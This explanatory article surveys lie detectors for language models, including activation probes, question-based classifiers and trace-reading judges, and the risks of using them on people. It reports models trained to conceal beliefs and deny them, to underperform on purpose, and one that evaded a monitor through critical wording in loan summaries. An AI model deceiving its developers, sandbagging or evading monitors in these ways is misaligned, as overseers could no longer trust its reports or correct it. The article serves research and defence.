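# Turning AI lie-detection methods on people, and the arms race between detection and deception

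## What counts as a lie, and what a lie detector measures

Lie detection means trying to work out whether a speaker believes what they are saying. For most of the past century it meant the polygraph, a machine that records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure during questioning. Since about 2022 researchers have also built lie detectors for language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because a model that misleads its developers about its abilities or aims could pass safety tests it should fail. A lie detector, defined broadly enough to include both the polygraph and these newer methods, is any procedure that gives a score or verdict on whether a statement is a lie.

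One worry about the newer work is that someone will use the tools on people, or trust lie detection on people because it worked on machines. Another is that better detection will favour deception that is harder to detect. How serious these worries are depends a good deal on what the tools measure, which in turn depends on what counts as a lie.

### Lies, mistakes and performances

A lie is a statement that its speaker believes to be false, made as if it were true. Because the definition depends on what the speaker believes, a true statement can be a lie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) includes an example from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. During the Spanish Civil War, Fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks that Gris is with his cousins but tells the guards that Gris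 is in the cemetery. By chance Gris is there, and the guards arrest him.

Small changes to the story produce cases that people confuse with lying. If Ibbieta had believed that Gris was in the cemetery, and Gris had been somewhere else, Ibbieta's statement would have been false but honest. If he had truthfully said that Gris used to sleep in the cemetery, hoping to send the guards the wrong way, he would have tried to deceive them without lying. Deception is the wider term. It means causing or trying to cause a false belief, whether by a lie, an omission or a misleading truth. An actor who speaks Ibbieta's line on stage neither lies nor deceives, because he does not present it to the audience as true.

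Philosophers disagree about whether a liar must intend to deceive. The standard definition requires it, but several philosophers have argued against the requirement. *Lying and Deception* (Fallis, 2010) discusses the dispute. If Ibbieta had known that the guards would not believe him, he could hardly have meant to fool them, yet many people would still call his answer a lie. Researchers who build lie detectors for AI systems often leave the intent to deceive out of their definition. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts as a lie any false statement that a model makes while believing it false, and notes that everyday usage is narrower.

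Deception can also be defined without reference to what the speaker believes. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, to avoid having to settle whether AI systems literally have beliefs. This definition provides a workable test of whether a system misleads its users, but it cannot identify lies, because the difference between a lie and a mistake is what the speaker believed.

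### When a model lies

Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model that developers fine-tune, or train further on selected examples, until it answers that the sky is green. The answer alone is not enough to determine whether the model is lying. The statement is a lie if the model still believes that the sky is blue, but a sincere error if the training has changed its belief. The training may also have installed only a reflex that links questions about the sky to the word "green", with no belief behind it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares behaviour of this last kind to an opossum playing dead, which fools predators but can be explained by instinct alone.

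Models also produce falsehoods when they lack the right answer and generate a plausible one, which researchers call hallucination. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reserves "lying" for cases where the model knows the true answer and has a stated or implied incentive to give a different one.

Researchers haven't settled what it means for a model to "know" or "believe" something, so in practice they substitute a test. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues ask a model each question five times, instructing it simply to be a helpful assistant. If the model gives the same answer each time, with no incentive to say anything else, they treat that answer as its default belief. They then discard every question on which the default belief is wrong. This kind of filtering makes every lie in the resulting tests a false statement too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth*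 (2025) likewise treats lies as a subset of untruths. Such tests contain no lies that happen to be true, like Ibbieta's, so they cannot fully separate a detector of lies from a detector of falsehoods.

Role-play is harder to classify. von Klinski and colleagues gave models instructions such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and asked whether the Earth is a globe. They label the resulting denials as lies because the denials contradict the model's default belief and because users read the same wrong content whatever the reason for it. Smith and colleagues doubt that such output shows any intent to deceive. In one widely used test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has reason to mislead the President about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with a passage of fiction that described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. When the researchers told the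 model after prompts from this test that it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to identifying itself as Gemini.

Smith and colleagues got a different result when the prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini rarely dropped the claim under ordinary questioning, and they infer that the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake. If a lie must be put forward as true, a model that plays a flat-earther on request looks closer to the actor than to Ibbieta. The convention that von Klinski and colleagues adopt is still useful for catching false content, but doing well by it doesn't show that a detector can catch a liar.

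### What the detectors observe

No detector observes a lie. Each one observes something that tends to accompany lying, and someone infers the lie from that.

The oldest signal used to detect lies in people is bodily arousal. A polygraph examiner compares a person's reactions to questions about the incident with their reactions to comparison questions. Brain-based tests look for patterns of blood flow or electrical activity that differ between lies and truths, or between familiar and unfamiliar details of a crime. Other methods use software to count features of wording, such as how often the speaker says "I", that may differ on average between liars and truth-tellers.

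Lie detectors can use a language model's wording, as they can a person's, along with some signals that people do not provide. A tester can ask follow-up questions, either "did you lie?" or a fixed set of unrelated yes/no questions, and train a classifier to recognise the pattern of answers that follows a lie. Many current models also write out a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, as they work towards an answer, and a second model can check the trace for signs that the answer contradicts it. When Cooney and colleagues tested this method, the second model rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counted as a lie. A tester can also use an activation probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal numerical states.

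An outside tester can use only as much of this as the developer gives access to. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie-detecting probes for four large models. They started with only the text of the reply, added the probabilities that the model gave to its words, and then added its internal layers one at a time, beginning with the layer nearest the output. Access to that first layer mattered most.

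A correlate of lying can appear without a lie. A frightened suspect, for example, can sweat while telling the truth. von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes have the same problem. They asked a model for 7 + 6 and told it to answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right ones, "[11]". A probe that has learned to detect disobedience, which often accompanies dishonesty in training examples, will flag the correct answer. They ran two more tests, one in which false answers were more probable than true ones and one in which a character in the prompt held a false belief. Each of the eight earlier probes they examined failed at least one of the three tests.

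### How researchers train an activation probe

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every word or word fragment into a long list of numbers, called activations. To train a probe, researchers start with examples they have labelled as lies or honest statements, which they usually get by instructing the model to deceive or to be honest. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), the training set consists of 306 pairs in which the model's reply is identical and only the user's instruction differs, so the label cannot be inferred from the reply's wording.

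The researchers record the activations for each example and look for a weighted sum that separates the two groups. For a linear probe, the commonest type, the score of a statement *x* is

*s*(*x*) = *w* · *h*(*x*) + *b*

where *h*(*x*) is the list of activations, *w* holds one weight for each number in the list, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until lies tend to score high and honest statements low. *Telling FIBS* (2026) does this, after rescaling the activations, by minimising a penalty that grows the further an example falls on the wrong side. The language model itself stays frozen throughout. Geometrically, the result is a flat boundary through the space of activations, the many-dimensional version of a line drawn between two clusters of dots.

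To turn a score into a verdict, someone has to choose a threshold, the score at which the detector flags a statement. A common method is to run the probe on ordinary, presumably honest answers and set the threshold so that it flags 1% of them; *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* uses 10,000 such samples. The researchers then measure performance on labelled examples that they kept out of training.

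### Thresholds and error rates

A hypothetical detector scores 1,000 statements from 0 to 10. Of these statements, 100 are lies and 900 are honest. The invented counts below show the results of applying three different thresholds to the same scores.

| Flag at or above | Lies flagged | Lies missed | Honest statements flagged | Honest statements passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95 | 5 | 180 | 720 |
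| 5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 |
| 8 | 55 | 45 | 9 | 891 |

The true positive rate is the share of lies that the detector flags. At a threshold of 5, it flags 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of honest statements that it flags, which at the same threshold is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 cuts the false positives from 45 to 9, but the detector misses 25 more lies. Lowering it from 5 to 3 catches 15 more lies but adds 135 false positives. As long as some honest statements score higher than some lies, no threshold eliminates both kinds of error, so choosing a threshold means deciding which error is worse.

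The base rate is the share of lies among all the statements tested, here 10%. The share of flagged statements that are honest depends on the base rate as well as the other two rates. If 10 of the thousand statements were lies instead of 100, the same detector at a threshold of 5 would flag 8 lies and about 50 honest statements.

A low base rate also makes plain accuracy misleading. A detector that never flagged anything would classify 900 of the 1,000 statements correctly. Researchers therefore often report balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the share of honest statements that the detector passes. The detector that never flags anything would score 50%, the same as a coin toss. But balanced accuracy can hide large differences in false alarms. It is 87.5% at a threshold of 3 and also at a threshold of 5, although the lower threshold produces four times as many false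 alarms. Another common measure, the AUROC, does not depend on a particular threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement.

Published figures can depend heavily on how the threshold was set. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that a linear probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of individual word fragments, pooled across all the ordinary answers, instead of one average score per answer. After the correction, the probe caught 73.2% of lies on the role-playing test, down from 96%.

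### Where the labels come from

Every count in the table requires ground truth, which is independent knowledge of which statements were lies. In a laboratory, researchers have it because they tell volunteers when to lie. In criminal cases, they often rely on confessions instead. But examiners mostly press for confessions from people who have just failed the test, so the test result helps produce the confessions later used to measure the test's accuracy.

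The difficulty is greater for AI systems. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception by a model. Cooney and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already means detecting a lie, so the only lies available for testing are those that some method can expose. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal things and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly hiding.

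Cooney and colleagues tried to remedy this by training models to hold a secret belief, for instance that the user is a woman, and to deny it when asked. Given a first-person sentence to translate into French, one of these models chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente", and its reasoning trace gave the user's gender as the reason. Asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender. On new tasks of this kind, the better of the two underlying models acted on the trained belief 78% of the time, which is fair evidence of a belief and not just a memorised response. To check that the models held the belief, the researchers discarded any response whose reasoning trace showed no clear sign of it. They acknowledge that this favours any detector that reads the trace.

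## How methods built for AI systems could be turned on people

The best lie detectors for language models rely on things people do not have, such as a written reasoning trace or internal states that a tester can record in full. Someone who wanted to use this research on people could therefore take only parts of it, and some parts transfer much more easily than others. They might borrow the statistics behind activation probes, the language models that act as judges, the style of questioning, or simply the reputation the methods have earned on machines.

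### Repurposing, dual use and function creep

Repurposing a tool means using it on subjects, or for ends, other than those its makers built and tested it for. This differs from dual use, where a tool serves good and bad ends while doing its ordinary job. For example, a developer can use a lie detector for language models to catch a model that hides its aims, and a fraudster can use the same detector to find a model whose lies go undetected. Both are testing a language model, so the published error rates give them at least some idea of how the detector will perform. An employer who tried the detector on job applicants would be repurposing it, and could do harm even with good intentions, because nobody has measured how often the detector is wrong about people.

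Function creep is the gradual spread of a tool to new uses, often without anyone deciding that it should spread, and the polygraph is a well-known case. According to *A Mental Trespass?* (Sen, Haut and colleagues, 2021), the polygraph was first put to practical use in 1921, and by the 1980s examiners were testing more than two million Americans a year. Job applicants missed out on work and government employees lost their jobs because of it. John Larson, the police officer who invented the modern instrument, came to call it "a Frankenstein's monster". The polygraph only ever spread from one group of people to another, whereas a detector built for AI systems would first have to move from machines to people.

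### Probes and brain scans

Brain decoding predates activation probes, although probes look more like mind-reading than anything else in this field and naturally raise the worry that they will lead to something similar for brains. Around 2000, researchers began studying lying with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks the changes in blood flow that accompany brain activity. By 2005 they could tell lies from truths in individual volunteers with over 75% accuracy, according to a 2012 review reprinted in *Transformative trustbuilding*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

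Some researchers modeled their probes for language models on brain imaging. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which supplied the training examples for several later lie detectors, compares its method to neuroimaging and calls it a "scan". The researcher designs a task, collects the model's neural activity and fits a linear model to it. Brain studies follow much the same steps. For *Decoding the processing of lying using functional connectivity MRI* (2015), Jiang, Liu and colleagues scanned 32 people who were answering questions truthfully, inversely or deceitfully. The researchers identified which brain regions were active together in each condition and looked for patterns that separated lying from telling the truth.

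Both kinds of study also depend on a principle neuroscientists call cognitive subtraction. If two conditions differ in only one respect, that one difference should explain any difference in activity. Researchers apply the same idea when they train probes on matched pairs of honest and dishonest examples.

The method for training a probe can be applied to people, but neuroscientists already had it. A probe trained on an AI model can't be reused on a person because its weights fit that particular model's activations, which a brain scan doesn't contain.

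Testers also lack the access to human brains that makes probes practical in AI models. In a model, a tester can read every activation for every word fragment. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a detector that scores each fragment as the model writes by averaging a probe's scores across the model's layers. An fMRI scanner produces one image of the whole brain every few seconds, in which time a person can say a whole sentence. The image shows blood flow, which is only an indirect sign of brain cell activity. Researchers often have to repeat each type of question up to a dozen times to get a usable signal.

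A model can also be copied and run again, which makes it easy to collect a lot of data. For one of their tests, Cooney and colleagues generated about 5,000 answers, half of them under instructions that encouraged lying, and they ran this test on 31 models. They could put the same question to a model with and without a reason to lie, and the model, unlike a person, would not remember the other version.

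### A lie predictor that also responds to selfishness

The most careful recent brain-scanning work shows that little of the signal may be about lying. Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, scanned 33 people while they played a game for money. On each turn, the player saw two ways of splitting a sum with a partner, for example $10 for the player and $7 for the partner, or the reverse. The partner could not see the amounts and had to choose using only the player's message, which had to be either true or false, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B". Nobody told the players to lie, but they did so when they wanted the larger share. The researchers could identify the lies because they knew the amounts.

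The same people also played a control game with the same payoffs. Its messages only expressed a preference, such as "I prefer that you choose option A", so players could still be selfish but could no longer lie.

The researchers trained a classifier on the lying game, leaving out one person at a time and testing it on that person. Given one averaged brain image of the person lying and one of the person telling the truth, it correctly identified which was which for 26 of the 33 people (78.8%). They then applied the same classifier to the control game, which involved no lying, and it separated selfish choices from generous ones for 23 people (69.7%). Chance alone could easily produce a gap of three people (P = 0.45), though a sample this small could also hide a real difference. Either way, the classifier was clearly detecting something that lying and selfishness have in common. It did no better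 than chance at distinguishing lies from selfish but honest choices.

Averaging over many decisions also makes the method look better than it is for interrogation, because an interrogator usually wants to know about one particular answer. On single decisions, the classifier's AUROC was only 56.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. On the control game, it was 55.4%.

Lee and colleagues then tried to remove the part of the signal that came from selfishness. If *w* is the classifier's list of weights, with one weight for each small region of the scan, and *c* records how strongly activity in each region goes with selfish choices in the control game, the corrected weights are

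*w*′ = *w* − *k* (*w* · *c* / *c* · *c*) *c*

The fraction measures how far *w* points in the same direction as *c*. The formula subtracts that overlap, scaled by the constant *k*. At *k* = 1, the corrected classifier has no overlap left with the selfishness pattern in the data used to compute *c*.

The correction reduced accuracy on the lying game only slightly, with the AUROC for single decisions falling from 56.6% to 56.0%. The classifier could now also distinguish lies from honest selfishness, but only barely. Its AUROC was 53.3%, which means it would score a lie higher than a selfish but honest message about 53 times in 100. Nobody could responsibly judge a suspect on that basis, but the result is useful for neuroscience because it suggests that some brain activity is specific to deception. After the correction, the superior frontal gyrus still helped to predict lies, whereas a visual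 area at the back of the brain did not.

Probes for language models have a similar weakness. In Apollo Research's *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that their probe gave much lower scores to ordinary answers unrelated to deception. They concluded that the probe might partly be detecting text about deception, whether or not the text was deceptive.

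The mathematics of the correction isn't specific to brains, and AI researchers already use something close to it. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on a model's activations, subtracted the direction it found, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated the process. In two of their larger models, they found nearly 100 directions that carried some information about deception. A technique refined on models, where experiments are easier to run, could in principle return to neuroscience and improve the analysis of scans, but it would not make the scans themselves sharper. Without a much better way to record brain activity, progress on probes gives little practical help to anyone who wants to read people's minds.

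### Language models that read text

A language model that judges text has a lower technical barrier to use on people than any of the other methods, and it needs no new hardware. Boxo and colleagues compared their probes with such a judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it a question and an argument that another model had written in reply, and asked for a verdict, a deception score and an explanation. The procedure doesn't require a machine to have written the argument. Someone could replace it with an employee's email or the transcript of an asylum interview, and the judge would still return a verdict, a score and a fluent explanation.

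Judges also improve without any work on lie detection. GPT-4o was around 10 percentage points more accurate than the smaller GPT-4o mini on the same task. Judges will probably improve somewhat further as general-purpose models get better, although gains in judging machine-written arguments may not carry over to what people write.

Researchers have already tried using general-purpose models to detect human lies. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tests several models on three collections of true and deceptive statements by people, two of which include video and sound. Part of the motivation is that people detect lies with only around 54% accuracy. The paper warns that it can be unclear whether automated systems have found patterns related to deception or are relying on statistical shortcuts. The title of *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) suggests that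 progress on detecting lies in human text has been limited.

A judge that looks for lies in an AI model's output can also read the model's reasoning trace. The best detector that Cooney and colleagues tested on models trained to lie was a judge that read the trace, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. People do not include a written record of their thoughts with each email, so a judge of human text has only the finished message.

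The other advantage of testing models is that someone can check the facts. Most tests use questions with known answers, such as trivia. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that using one model to verify another's claims may fail when the liar knows more than the verifier, as with lies about private information. With people, this would be the normal situation. If an employer wonders whether an employee was really ill on Monday, the answer would not be in any language model's training data.

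Neither problem would stop anyone from using such a judge, because it produces an answer even when it has no grounds for one. The person it judges may never find out. Sen and colleagues worried about cameras that could test people for lies at a distance and without their consent. A text judge needs even less access to the person, since it can work on messages someone wrote years ago for another purpose.

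Sen and colleagues also distinguish "truth metering", which assesses whether people believe what they are saying, from "thought exposing", which predicts what they are privately thinking. With most equipment these would be separate engineering projects, but a language model's user can switch between them by changing a line in the prompt. For example, a user who has asked whether an email is honest can then ask what its author really thinks of the company, though the model may well be wrong about both.

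### Asking unrelated questions

Pacchiardi and colleagues adapted the questioning of suspected liars to language models, and their method at first looks easy to use on people. They suspected that a model that had just lied would answer later questions differently, even if those questions had nothing to do with the lie. They wrote 48 yes/no questions, of which 24 were about lying ("Is it ever wrong to lie?"), 10 were factual ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?") and 14 were ambiguous or meaningless, including one in an invented language. They asked a model these questions after each suspected lie and trained a simple classifier on the answers. Just asking "Did you just lie?" was useless, because GPT-3.5, the model they used to train the classifier, never answered yes after lying.

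The classifier separated GPT-3.5's lies from its honest answers almost perfectly when the model was instructed to lie. It did less well, with an AUROC of 0.76, on 52 role-playing scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie but didn't instruct it to. In one scenario, a police officer interviews the model about a burglary it witnessed. The burglars know who the model is and will make its life miserable if it talks.

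Police interviewers sometimes ask unexpected questions for a related purpose. The theory is that liars prepare answers to the questions they expect, while honest people can answer almost anything from memory. If two suspects claim to have had lunch together, an interviewer might ask each separately where the other sat, then look for contradictions, vagueness or hesitation.

An unexpected question in a police interview is still about the event, and it works by asking for details that the liar has not invented yet. Pacchiardi and colleagues instead asked language models a fixed list of questions unrelated to the lie. These more closely resemble the control questions in a polygraph test, such as "Have you ever stolen office supplies from work?" But polygraph examiners use the reaction to a control question only as a baseline, while the test for language models uses the answers to the unrelated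 questions as the evidence of lying.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also say that they do not fully understand why the method generalises to new models, or why meaningless questions help. They found that the classifier's score correlated strongly (0.84 to 0.96) with the probability that the model would lie again in its next answers. This suggests that the classifier partly detects whether a model is set to keep lying, which is common when a model is instructed to lie. A person who lies to the police about a burglary has no reason to also lie in answer to a factual question about Venezuela. Even the models mostly answered unrelated factual questions truthfully when they were lying for a purpose. In the role-playing scenarios, a classifier using only the models' yes/no answers to the factual questions had an AUROC of just 0.53.

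Some of the procedure is impossible with people. After each question, the researchers reset the conversation to just after the lie, so that no answer could influence the next one. The classifier also works better if it uses the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no" instead of the answer itself. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a variant that asks the model "Was your last response deceptive?", fills in the answer "No" and then applies a probe to the model's activations. A tester cannot fill in a suspect's answer and then measure how the suspect's brain reacts to having said it.

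Only the general idea of looking for a pattern across many answers remains, and psychologists had that idea long before language models existed. The 2023 results have not held up well even for machines. When Cooney and colleagues tried a version of the method on models trained to lie, its balanced accuracy was close to chance.

### Borrowed authority

A method can affect people without anyone adapting it. Suppose that a company selling lie-detection software for job interviews tells its customers that similar technology catches lying chatbots more than 90% of the time. The customers are likely to find this reassuring. The reasoning they are being invited to accept goes roughly as follows:

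1. Detectors of this type are accurate on AI systems.
2. They are accurate because they respond to lying.
3. Lying leaves the same kind of trace in people as in AI systems.
4. Therefore detectors of this type will be accurate on people.

Lie detectors for AI systems have been accurate only under particular conditions. Boxo and colleagues reported a best accuracy of over 90%, on models they had told to argue for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. On their smallest models, the probes did no better than chance. They also acknowledge a gap between their experiment and real deception, citing earlier research on human lying. In tests by Cooney and colleagues, detectors that used activations or answer probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 when prompts told the models to lie. When the researchers trained the same base models to lie, the median fell to between 0.50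 and 0.65. If detectors become less accurate when models come to lie in a different way, there is little reason to expect them to be accurate on people.

The second premise is doubtful because detectors often respond to things that merely accompany lying, as with the probes that flagged disobedience or text about deception. Those things will be different in people. A frightened applicant and a chatbot playing a secret agent may both trigger false alarms, but for unrelated reasons, so we can't infer the error rate for one from the error rate for the other.

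The third premise has the least support. Smith and colleagues argue that a detector can generalise only if some mechanism is consistently active whenever the subject lies. To the extent that interrogation works on people, it does so because liars are more likely to be under stress, though people can also lie without stress. Nobody has shown that language models have a counterpart to this. Smith and colleagues expect each of the simpler kinds of deception in models to have its own mechanism. They also note that a model's beliefs are less stable than a person's and depend far more on context, so what a lie contradicts may differ between models and people.

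Success at detecting lies in AI models may be a reason to run a study on people, but it cannot replace that study. Both Boxo and colleagues and Cooney and colleagues found that detectors work better on more capable models, at least when prompts tell the models to lie. One could argue from this trend that detectors might work better still on people, who are more capable in many ways. But the trend holds among systems that share a basic design and that testers can read in the same way, and people differ from those systems in both respects.

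Brain scanning has already been through something similar. Two American universities licensed the technology to the start-ups Cephos and No Lie MRI after the 2005 results, which came from healthy volunteers lying with the researchers' approval. According to the review in *Transformative trustbuilding*, nobody had measured what share of the people who failed such a test would actually be liars, and there had been no progress on the question seven years later. The companies still pressed for their scans to be used in court, but judges in two American cases refused in 2012, according to *fMRI and Lie Detection*.

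Interest in the idea has continued despite those refusals. The review recommends that courts keep such evidence out until proper trials establish its error rates. The forum post adds a far more hopeful preface, which imagines lie detection in hiring, among groups of friends and as "an immune system for deceptively aligned humans". In AI safety, "deceptively aligned" describes a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals. The preface is about brain imaging, not detectors for AI systems, but it shows how easily terms for machines can be applied to people. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection*, a review article, suggests a narrower use. In special cases, interrogators could put a suspect in a scanner and show them pictures of the crime scene, instead of gathering information through PEACE, a standard framework for police interviews.

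### Has anyone done it yet?

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a case of a lie detector built for AI systems being used on people, so the worry about repurposing is a forecast. The closest work is *Hidden in Plain Sight*, but it tests general-purpose models that were not designed to detect lies by AI systems. Even transfer in the other direction has had little attention. Pacchiardi and colleagues noted in 2023 that researchers had built classifiers for human lies but had not studied whether those classifiers worked on text written by models.

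The lack of published cases is stronger evidence of non-use for some methods than for others. A project to adapt activation probes to brain scans would need a laboratory, volunteers and money, and would probably produce published papers. It may already be common for managers to paste employees' emails into a chatbot and ask whether the emails are honest, but this would leave no public trace.

Researchers have not always considered that their methods could be used on people. The ethics statement in *How to Catch an AI Liar* discusses whether the work could help people make models lie and concludes that the risk is small, but it doesn't mention use on people. That omission is understandable because the method relies on resetting the conversation, which can't be done with a person. It would be more serious in a paper about judges that read text.

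In 2021 Sen and colleagues predicted that accurate AI lie detection for people was inevitable. They cited cheaper computing, better computer vision, new ways to collect recordings of people lying, and government interest, including a 2019 competition run by an American intelligence research agency. None of these depends on research on AI systems that lie, and companies already sell lie detectors designed for people from the start. If the prediction comes true, lie detectors for AI systems may have contributed little to the technology. They could still help vendors sell it, since quoting an accuracy figure from a chatbot experiment requires no engineering.

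## Detector errors and false accusations

An accuracy figure alone is of little use to a job applicant or a suspect, who also needs to know how often the detector flags honest people, whether it works on people unlike those in the study, and what the employer or the police will do after it flags someone.

### How well software detects lies in text

The broadest estimate for people comes from *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, a review of 25 years of research on software that sorts written or transcribed statements into truths and lies. The review covers 289 reports on 6,136 classifiers, 3,653 of which had results that could be pooled. The pooled accuracy averaged 74.4% (95% confidence interval 71.2% to 77.4%). This figure assumes that half of the statements are lies, so guessing would score 50%.

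Software does much better than unaided people, who barely beat guessing even when judging credibility is part of their job. But it does little better than people who follow a method. Researchers who score statements by hand for features such as sensory detail reach about 70% accuracy, and interviewers who use techniques that make lying more mentally demanding reach about 71%. Because such different methods reach similar accuracy, the reviewers suspect a ceiling of 70% to 75%.

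After allowing for other differences between studies, the reviewers found large language models 1.2 percentage points less accurate than simple statistical classifiers. Smaller and older language models, such as Google's BERT, were 3.5 points more accurate than the simple classifiers. Researchers could fine-tune the smaller models on labelled lies but mostly just prompted the large ones, so the result may reflect the prompting more than the models. It also rests on only 12 reports, and the reviewers ended their search for studies at the end of 2025.

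Accuracy in real use would probably be lower than 74.4%. Researchers tested only about 24% of the classifiers on a different dataset from the one used in training, and accuracy fell by an average of 4.7 points when they did. About a quarter of all the reports used the same collections of reviews, with genuine ones from TripAdvisor and fakes written by paid crowdworkers, so a classifier can score well on them by learning to tell travellers from crowdworkers.

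Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, tried to remove shortcuts like this. They asked people to argue for a given statement in German or English and to report what they really believed. An argument counted as deceptive if its writer did not believe the statement, even if the statement was true. In two of the three collections, participants reported their beliefs both before and after writing, in case writing the argument had changed their minds.

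Several types of model that do well on older datasets performed close to chance on these arguments. Large language models classified most of the arguments as truthful, and bigger models had the same bias. Their explanations suggested that they treated factual correctness and expressions of personal opinion as signs of honesty. When the researchers asked them to reason step by step, the models were biased towards classifying arguments as deceptive instead. This may be an unusually hard test, because someone writing an argument for a researcher has little to lose and may show few signs of lying.

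Language models can also lean towards belief in one setting and suspicion in another. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged recordings of people. Its best accuracy was 57.7%, on people describing their feelings about friends, where it leaned towards believing them. When it judged people being questioned about cheating, it called more than three-quarters of them liars. *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), a university news release on the research, reports that in one study the model correctly identified 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, a rate at which it would accuse about four out of five honest people.

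Because Gemini 1.5 Flash tends to judge statements as lies, it does worst when most people are honest. On interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy, it scored 15.9% when the researchers used a realistic share of liars. It is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may do better. But *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, an earlier paper by Markowitz and Hancock, found the opposite bias, with models calling 67% to 99% of messages true, compared with 59% to 64% for people. An error rate measured in one setting therefore doesn't reliably predict the error rate in another.

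### How well detectors work on AI systems

Detectors for AI systems can look more accurate than this, but their accuracy depends heavily on the kind of lie. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors, and all but the judge that read the reasoning trace did much worse on trained lies than on prompted ones. The researchers had trained 13 models to hide behaviours such as inventing academic citations or underperforming on maths questions in English, and to deny them when asked. They trained each detector afresh for each model, so the drop did not come from reusing a detector on an unfamiliar model. The table gives median scores for the three detectors that did worse.

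| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the reply | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated yes/no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

Although the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, its verdicts were little better than chance. This suggests that its scores still carried some information but that the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary answers, did not suit answers about hidden behaviour. A better threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy, but finding one would require labelled examples of these lies, which a developer looking for unknown lies does not have.

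Cooney and colleagues also used prompts, without any training, to make models hide a belief about the user's gender. The linear probe and the unrelated questions still did about as badly as guessing, so training was not the only cause of the drop. Only the "did you lie?" probe kept its accuracy on the prompted version, at 0.85, so training probably caused its drop.

### Why the labels are hard to trust

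All these figures depend on researchers knowing which statements were lies, but in studies of people they often don't know. *A persistent accuracy ceiling* graded the ground truth in each of its 289 reports and found that only 36 (12.46%) used clear, verifiable labels. In those studies, for example, volunteers described an object or a video that the researchers could also see, or took part in a mock crime.

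In the largest group, 110 reports, researchers told participants when to lie and trusted them to comply. Those instructions are a weak check on whether a statement is true, because people add false details to true accounts and base lies on real memories. Classifiers in these studies scored 5.7 points higher than classifiers in studies with verifiable labels, possibly because the instructions produced unusually clear-cut lies and truths.

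Another 75 reports used labels inferred from something else, such as a court's decision or an observer's impression. One widely reused dataset consists of testimony from public trials, labelled using the evidence and the verdict. If a court disbelieves an honest witness, a classifier that also labels the witness a liar is scored as correct. Researchers who study lies with real consequences usually face this problem. Those who set up lies in a laboratory can verify more of their labels, but they learn less about how people lie when it matters.

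It is hard to tell whether an AI system is deceiving deliberately or by reflex. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor missed. It might have been hiding its reasons, or it might have picked up an unplanned habit of wording. The summaries alone don't show whether they should be labelled deceptive, so a detector tested on them could be wrongly credited or blamed.

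### What a flag means for one person

Even if the labels were perfect and the 74.4% figure held in real use, a flag would often be weak evidence. Suppose an agency tests 10,000 people, 100 of whom lie, and its software correctly flags 74.4% of the liars and correctly passes 74.4% of the honest people. The equal rates are an assumption, because the pooled figure does not separate the two kinds of error.

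The software flags about 74 of the 100 liars. It also flags about 2,534 of the 9,900 honest people (25.6%), so only about one in 35 of the people it flags lied.

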